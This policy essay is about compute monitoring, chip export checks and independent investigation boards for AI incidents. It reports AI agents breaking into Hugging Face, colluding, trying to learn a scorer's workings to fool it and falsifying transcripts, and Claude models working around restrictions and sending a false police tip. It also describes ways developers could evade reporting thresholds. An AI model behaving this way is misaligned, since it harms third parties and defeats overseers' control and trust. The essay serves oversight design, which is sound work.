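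A location check can show whether an exported chip is still where it should be. For example, a server in Singapore sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, because no signal travels faster than light, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, since the network may just be busy.

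Since 2025, Nvidia has offered a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove which chips they have and where. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require foreign firms that specialise in renting out its chips to use the tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. BIS uses the tool's records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January, reported that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Even if every chip in the tool were five times as fast as an H100, the tool would cover only about 3% of that total.

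The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some such check on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers are considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott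 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The FDA has a similar problem with foreign drug factories that get weeks of notice.

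### What cloud companies could report

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies check their largest customers' identities, as banks do. Heim and colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), describing four jobs for these companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

Suppose a customer asks to rent a large cluster. The cloud company first checks the customer's identity and ultimate owner. It then multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the rental to find the largest model the customer could train. If the result is above a threshold, the company asks whether the customer plans a training run and sends a report to the regulator.

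The United States briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the location and size of any cluster that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that were training powerful models. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

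The November 2026 rule brings back some customer checks for a narrower purpose. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

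That threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A data centre operator therefore has to find out who owns its larger customers. But the rule doesn't require the operator to report what an American or British customer trains, so the rule does little to help a regulator find new developers in its own country.

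### Checking what the chips did

An inspector might also want to verify a developer's account of how it used its chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to do this without making the developer reveal its models or data.

Each chip would occasionally log a coded fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to match each fingerprint to a recorded run. The inspector and developer would together check that repeating the recorded training produces those weights. If 1% of the developer's chips held fingerprints from a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

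The inspector could learn how much compute a run used, whether its data included code for cyberattacks, and how the finished model scored on agreed tests. But Shavit presented only a design, and it had unsolved technical problems. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and millions more chips have gone on sale since. As of 2026, neither US nor EU law requires anything like Shavit's design.

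In a simpler but less informative check, an auditor would send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but Belfield notes that the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

### A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. Training runs reach only part of this speed because chips have to wait for data and for one another. If a run achieves 40% of it, then 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes:

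10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each chip, renting them would cost $139 million. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The run would need about 41 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use.

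A cloud company could hardly overlook this customer, whose 29,000 chips would work together day and night for more than three months, constantly exchanging data and regularly saving very large files. Computers running a chatbot, by contrast, are busier during the day than at night. The cloud company still wouldn't know what the model was learning unless it looked at the customer's data.

Biden's cluster rule would not have covered this cluster, because 29,000 H100s can perform only about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> such operations a second. The developer would still have had to report the training run. The cluster also makes up less than 0.2% of the world's stock in January 2026, which could have supported about 500 such runs at once.

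Suppose Larkfield wants to hide this run from a regulator that makes cloud companies report any run above 10<sup>25.7</sup> FLOP, or about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It could train for 25 days at each of four cloud companies, using a different subsidiary each time, and copy the partly trained model from one to the next. Each company would see only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and report nothing. A partly trained model with a trillion parameters and the data needed to resume training take up perhaps 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

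The regulator could lower the threshold and add up the reports for customers with the same owner. With a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Larkfield would have to split the run into at least 100 parts. But 290 H100s can perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so the regulator would also receive reports about many harmless customers. The law could provide a partial remedy by banning the splitting of a training run to avoid a report. American law has a similar rule for cash deposits. Banks must report deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

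The November rule is harder to evade this way. A Chinese developer limited to 760 H100s at a time would need more than ten years to finish the run. It could try to use many data centres at once, but the rule adds together the compute of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system.

### Training that is cheaper, scattered or hard to recognise

Training across several sites would be easier to hide if the sites rarely had to exchange data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents and methods that greatly reduce this traffic. By a standard estimate, that run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of the run in the example. The run shows that training across distant sites works, but not that anyone can secretly train a frontier model this way.

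The falling compute requirement for training is a more certain problem. If better methods halve the compute needed for the same performance each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, then after three years a developer could match the example model with 3,600 H100s instead of 29,000. Shavit accepts that older and unmonitored chips will always allow some runs that are too small to detect. Compute monitoring is therefore better at finding the first company to reach a new ability than at finding the companies that copy it later.

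Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognise. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Generating those attempts looks much like answering customers' requests, and the computers doing it need to communicate with one another much less than in pre-training. A cloud company could easily mistake this training for a chatbot serving many customers.

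Caputo would also monitor the compute used to run models, since letting a finished model reason for longer requires no new training run. This would produce a lot of irrelevant information, because most AI compute already goes to running models. Sastry and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business once estimated that running models made up 90% of its machine-learning work. They also note that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, so a thief could run a stolen copy without standing out.

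### Developers that own their chips

Reports from cloud providers work best for developers that rent their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. A regulator could therefore check either developer's figures against its suppliers' records, but the suppliers may be reluctant to help because these developers are among their biggest customers.

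Google trains its models on its own chips, so it would be reporting on itself. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI also owned most of the compute it used, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered buying more of their own. A rule that covered only cloud companies would give developers another reason to buy their own compute.

A register of chip owners would cover these clusters, and officials could compare it with electricity use, building permits and satellite images. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Officials who know that a building contains 29,000 chips also don't necessarily know what the chips are used for. Google and Meta, for example, use many of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

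### Megaspeed and diverted chips

The weaknesses of chip tracking became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, since 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. No charges or court filings were public as of December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) adds that public records do not establish that anyone illegally diverted chips to China.

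On December 1, House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had followed the export rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg earlier in the year. Hashim and colleagues report that she later disputed his answer.

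Even a perfect count might not have resolved both suspicions about Megaspeed. If chips left Singapore for China, a location check or a surprise inspection could show that they were missing. But Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). In that case, every chip could be in the right building, and only the customer records would show who was using them.

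Scott told the hearing that Chinese developers had reportedly used American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule aims to close this loophole. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access contestable, so investigators might have struggled to prove a crime even with complete customer records.

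The case also suggests that having few suppliers doesn't guarantee quick enforcement. Nvidia is easy for the US government to find, and officials had been looking into one of its customers for about two years. But they still needed to trace chips and customers abroad, which takes investigators, foreign cooperation and the political will to pursue a very valuable company.

### The privacy objection

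Compute records can reveal a lot about lawful work. If a drug company suddenly rents 5,000 chips, a competitor might guess that it has found something promising. A hospital's cloud provider might have to examine patient data to learn what the hospital is training. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a government collected such information, spies could target it. A government could also misuse the information, for example to cut off computing power to its critics.

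Location checks raise a similar concern abroad. A foreign company may not want chips that report to an American manufacturer whose records go to the US government. If it bought Chinese chips instead, American officials could no longer monitor it at all.

Regulators can limit the intrusion by collecting only a customer's identity, number of chips and hours of use, and by asking for more only when they have a specific reason. A high reporting threshold also keeps most private individuals out of the reports, since 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 an hour for an H100. Lowering the threshold to catch split training runs would weaken this protection, because 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP costs only $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

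Shavit's proposal excludes personal computers. Catching every misuse of a model through its hardware would require watching what people do on their own machines, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. This protects privacy, but it also means compute monitoring can't cover people who run small open-weight models at home.

### Whom to visit

Compute records would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A regulator with reports from cloud companies could replace such estimates with actual figures, and could notice a sixth developer that everyone had overlooked. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so the regulator would have to sort through many other large users.

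This sorting need not take many staff. Suppose cloud companies send 400 reports a year, and officials spend 25 hours on each, then visit 40 of the customers at 200 hours a visit. The total is 18,000 hours, less than the 24,000 budgeted for closely overseeing a single developer in the earlier capacity formula. These numbers are guesses, and tracking chips abroad would take more people. Still, a regulator that could closely oversee only seven companies could screen hundreds this way.

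The records would not show whether any of the companies' models were safe. Larkfield's model can break into a water utility, but another company could use the same number of chips for the same number of days to train a model that can't, and the two bills would look identical. Larkfield's filters use so little compute that the bill wouldn't show whether the company had installed them, and further training that removed the model's safeguards could easily go unnoticed too. An expert would still have to visit Larkfield and test the model, and the test would take as long as before.

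## Investigating AI incidents

Regulators can use compute records to decide which company to visit, but their inspectors still have to look for problems there. An incident investigator starts with something that has already gone wrong, such as the hypothetical attack on a town's water described earlier. The investigator can then trace the causes beyond Larkfield to failures that inspectors stationed at developers would probably never see, like a deployer switching off a filter or a water company using an old password.

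Investigators' workload depends mostly on the number of incidents. Six serious incidents a year create about as much work whether six developers cause them or sixty do. More developers will probably cause more incidents, but a new developer that causes none takes up none of the investigators' time.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and some accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Americans own more than 200,000 civil aircraft, far too many for officials to watch closely. The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year with a budget of $145 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). At the end of September 2025 it had 416 employees, down from a high of 445 the year before, partly because of a federal hiring freeze.

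So few people can handle so many cases because most cases are small. In 2025, staff issued 1,418 reports on the board's behalf, and the board itself adopted only 18, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Investigators travelled to 242 accidents in the United States. Even so, the agency can't keep up with everything. A 20-page appendix to the report lists investigations the agency did not complete, including pipeline and rail accidents it had a duty to investigate.

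The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) started in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated the two in 1974, reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent from any other". The department writes safety rules and runs air traffic control, so its own mistakes may contribute to a crash. The NTSB can't make rules or punish anyone, so it has no rules of its own to defend.

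The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and it takes custody of wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA can each lend specialists, who help collect facts under an NTSB investigator's direction. The NTSB excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff do the analysis. A manufacturer's engineers may try to steer attention away from their employer's mistakes, but the pilots' union has good reason to object if they do. Larkfield, the deployer and the water utility could check one another in the same way after an attack on the utility.

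The NTSB looks for the cause of an accident and doesn't decide who is legally at fault. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes people somewhat more willing to talk, although victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges using other evidence.

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it issued urgent recommendations within two months, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The FAA has been slower to act on later ones. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NTSB called the agency's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. One of them would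 require equipment that, according to the NTSB's chair, could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. A board inside the FAA might have found it hard to criticise the agency so openly.

Full investigations are slow. The NTSB took 17 months to explain the Boeing door plug failure. At Google's pace in autumn 2026, a developer would release about 32 models in that time. An AI board would need to publish early findings within weeks, as the NTSB does with urgent recommendations, and finish the full report later.

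### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants. It works much like the NTSB, on about a tenth of the budget. Its inspector general found that the board struggled to investigate a growing backlog of accidents because of vacancies, some of them in critical posts and more than a year old, according to an article shared by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In 2022 the inspector general urged the board to fill its investigator posts quickly, and the board replied that it was hiring and had simplified its reviews of reports, according to The Independent. The board later cleared the backlog.

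The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) should by law have five members but has had only two since July 2025, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Both must agree before the board can act. If one left, the other could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*.

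The CSB may also lose its funding. President Trump proposed eliminating it in fiscal year 2026, but Congress gave it $14 million, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). The president has again proposed no funding for fiscal year 2027, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

The number of chemical companies didn't cause these problems. A president can weaken an independent board by not nominating anyone to it. A law creating an AI board could guard against this by letting members stay until their successors arrive and letting senior staff publish findings when too few members remain to vote.

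### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

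OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Reporters had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. Agents had also falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators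 saw was a small and obvious trial.

The investigators learned a lot in six days, and their findings corrected the public account. But OpenAI decided what they could look into. It limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

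The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal for such investigations that METR had published in late July. The table compares the proposal with what happened.

| | METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | Use of every model involved | No use of the main one, which OpenAI had locked away |
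| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI, many with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

The first batch held only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators pointed out what this might miss, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a broader search that overlapped with the first. If OpenAI had been less cooperative, the investigators would have had to publish with the smaller set, whereas the NTSB could have issued a subpoena.

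The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and reading them all would take one person about 81 working years. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

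The investigators also disclosed that METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. They write that the text notes any omission that matters to their conclusions, and they stand by those conclusions. But they admit that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure because they don't need Boeing's permission to investigate.

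Leicht complains that the evaluators got "all of six days" and that their access was purely voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) calls companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

These criticisms are fair, but the short visit had the advantage of speed. The outside account appeared 37 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, while the company was still deciding what to change. Officials could use a quick report like this as a first stage. They would still need someone to answer the questions OpenAI excluded, especially whether its new safeguards work.

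### Anthropic's disclosure and the European inquiries

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

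In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, calling the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In that time, a more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

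Outsiders learned of these events because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A company that searched less carefully would have had less to disclose and might have looked safer. Counts of disclosed incidents are therefore a poor way to compare developers, and a regulator that punished every disclosure would discourage companies from searching.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, which cited a Bloomberg report of December 4. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

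That argument is stronger for some models than for others. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market. If the exemption covers the research model, the Commission might be able to investigate only a small part of the attack.

The Commission would investigate incidents and could then fine the companies, two jobs that the United States keeps separate in aviation. Fines may make developers more careful, but an engineer who fears that an honest answer will cost the company 3% of its turnover has reason to say as little as possible. A separate board could find the cause while the Commission decided on penalties.

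### Who must report, and how fast

No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. California, New York and the EU have each created a duty to report, but with different deadlines.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
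| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Who can take action | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Commission, which can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the company |

The EU's code of practice makes "without undue delay" more precise for companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

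These deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, so a report would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 under California's law. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21, before any of those dates. Most of the delay came between the height of the attack, on July 11 to 13, and the discovery. A shorter deadline wouldn't reduce that delay, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. Regulators could instead require developers to monitor their agents, and could test the monitoring by planting fake incidents.

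California's law might not have covered the attack. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about agents that falsified their records to fool a scorer. The false police tip would almost certainly not count. A good reporting law would include such near misses, perhaps with a shorter form and no penalty for companies that report promptly.

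These duties also apply only to developers. If the deployer in the Larkfield example had switched off a filter, neither the California nor the New York law would require it to tell anyone. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

### Evidence in many hands

Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash, and their owners can't withhold them from investigators after an accident. By contrast, most evidence about an AI incident exists only on the computers of the companies involved. Larkfield would have the model and the record of requests, the deployer would have its instructions to the model, and the utility would have the commands that reached the pumps. Any of them might delete its records on a routine schedule before investigators arrived. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home,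 Larkfield would have no record of the attack.

A law could require developers and large deployers to keep certain records for a fixed period, such as six months, and to preserve everything relevant once an incident occurs, including the exact version of the model involved, because the developer may have updated it since. But storing customers' conversations for longer gives hackers and curious employees more opportunity to read them. Investigators could reduce this risk by leaving the records with the company under seal and asking only for the parts they need.

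Some harms are too thinly spread for any one company to notice. Suppose a Larkfield update causes a serious error once in every 10,000 tasks, and 2,000 deployers each run 500 tasks a year. The update would cause about 100 errors a year. About 1,900 deployers would see no error, and nearly all the others would see only one, which they would probably blame on bad luck or their own staff. If one in ten reported the error, a national office would receive about ten reports, enough to notice a pattern if each report named the model and its version.

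NASA has collected aviation incident reports since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for AI could accept reports from deployers, users and developers' employees. It would need few frontier experts, since software could group similar reports and people would examine only the groups that looked serious.

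### Staffing an AI investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Leicht's plan for outside evaluators would be quicker to set up than such a board because it needs only a request from the White House. Leicht thinks that officials will want to act after the next incident, and that an investigation would do less damage than new export controls or a team from the NSA.

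The United States tried something similar for cyberattacks in 2022, when the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members came from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a harsh report on security failures at Microsoft that had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacks of phone companies. An arrangement that depends on the White House, as Leicht's would, could end just as suddenly. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish, though the CSB's experience suggests that a president could still leave it without members.

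The board should also be separate from the agencies that test models. According to LawAI, the UK's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. If the institute had housed Britain's investigators, they would have had to investigate their own colleagues.

The table estimates the staff needed by a board that receives 300 reports a year, looks briefly into 30 of them and fully investigates six. A full investigation takes nine people four months, which falls within METR's estimate of weeks or months. Each person works 1,600 hours a year, as in the earlier estimates. The table's other figures are guesses. For comparison, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

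| Work | Cases a year | Hours per case | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reports | 300 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Short inquiries | 30 | 400 | 7.5 |
| Full investigations | 6 | 4,800 | 18 |
| Total | | | 27 |

About 62% of the NTSB's staff in fiscal year 2025 worked in its investigation and engineering offices. At that ratio, 27 investigators would need 16 colleagues such as lawyers and managers. At the earlier figure of $400,000 per post, all 43 would cost about $17 million a year, slightly more than the CSB's budget.

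Computing could cost more than the staff. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days. At that rate, an investigation lasting 80 working days would cost $5.3 million, and six such investigations would cost $32 million. Investigators probably wouldn't keep up that pace for four months. Still, the board would need its own computing budget instead of free credits from the companies it was investigating.

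Incidents also tend to cluster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute announced their containment failures within a few weeks of one another. Three full investigations at once would occupy all 27 investigators, leaving nobody to screen new reports. The board could keep a list of outside experts to call on, as the NTSB does with manufacturers and unions, but it would have to check each one for ties to the company involved.

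The earlier estimate was that close oversight with embedded evaluators would take 153 people for six developers and 1,190 for sixty. An investigation board of 43 people would be enough for either group if the number of incidents stayed the same. If ten times as many developers caused ten times as many incidents, the board would need about 430 people, roughly the size of the NTSB. It could instead investigate a smaller share of the incidents, as the NTSB does with road crashes.

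The board could learn from a false police tip or the break-in at Hugging Face before anything worse happened. But if the first serious incident were an engineered virus, the board could investigate only after the virus had begun to spread.
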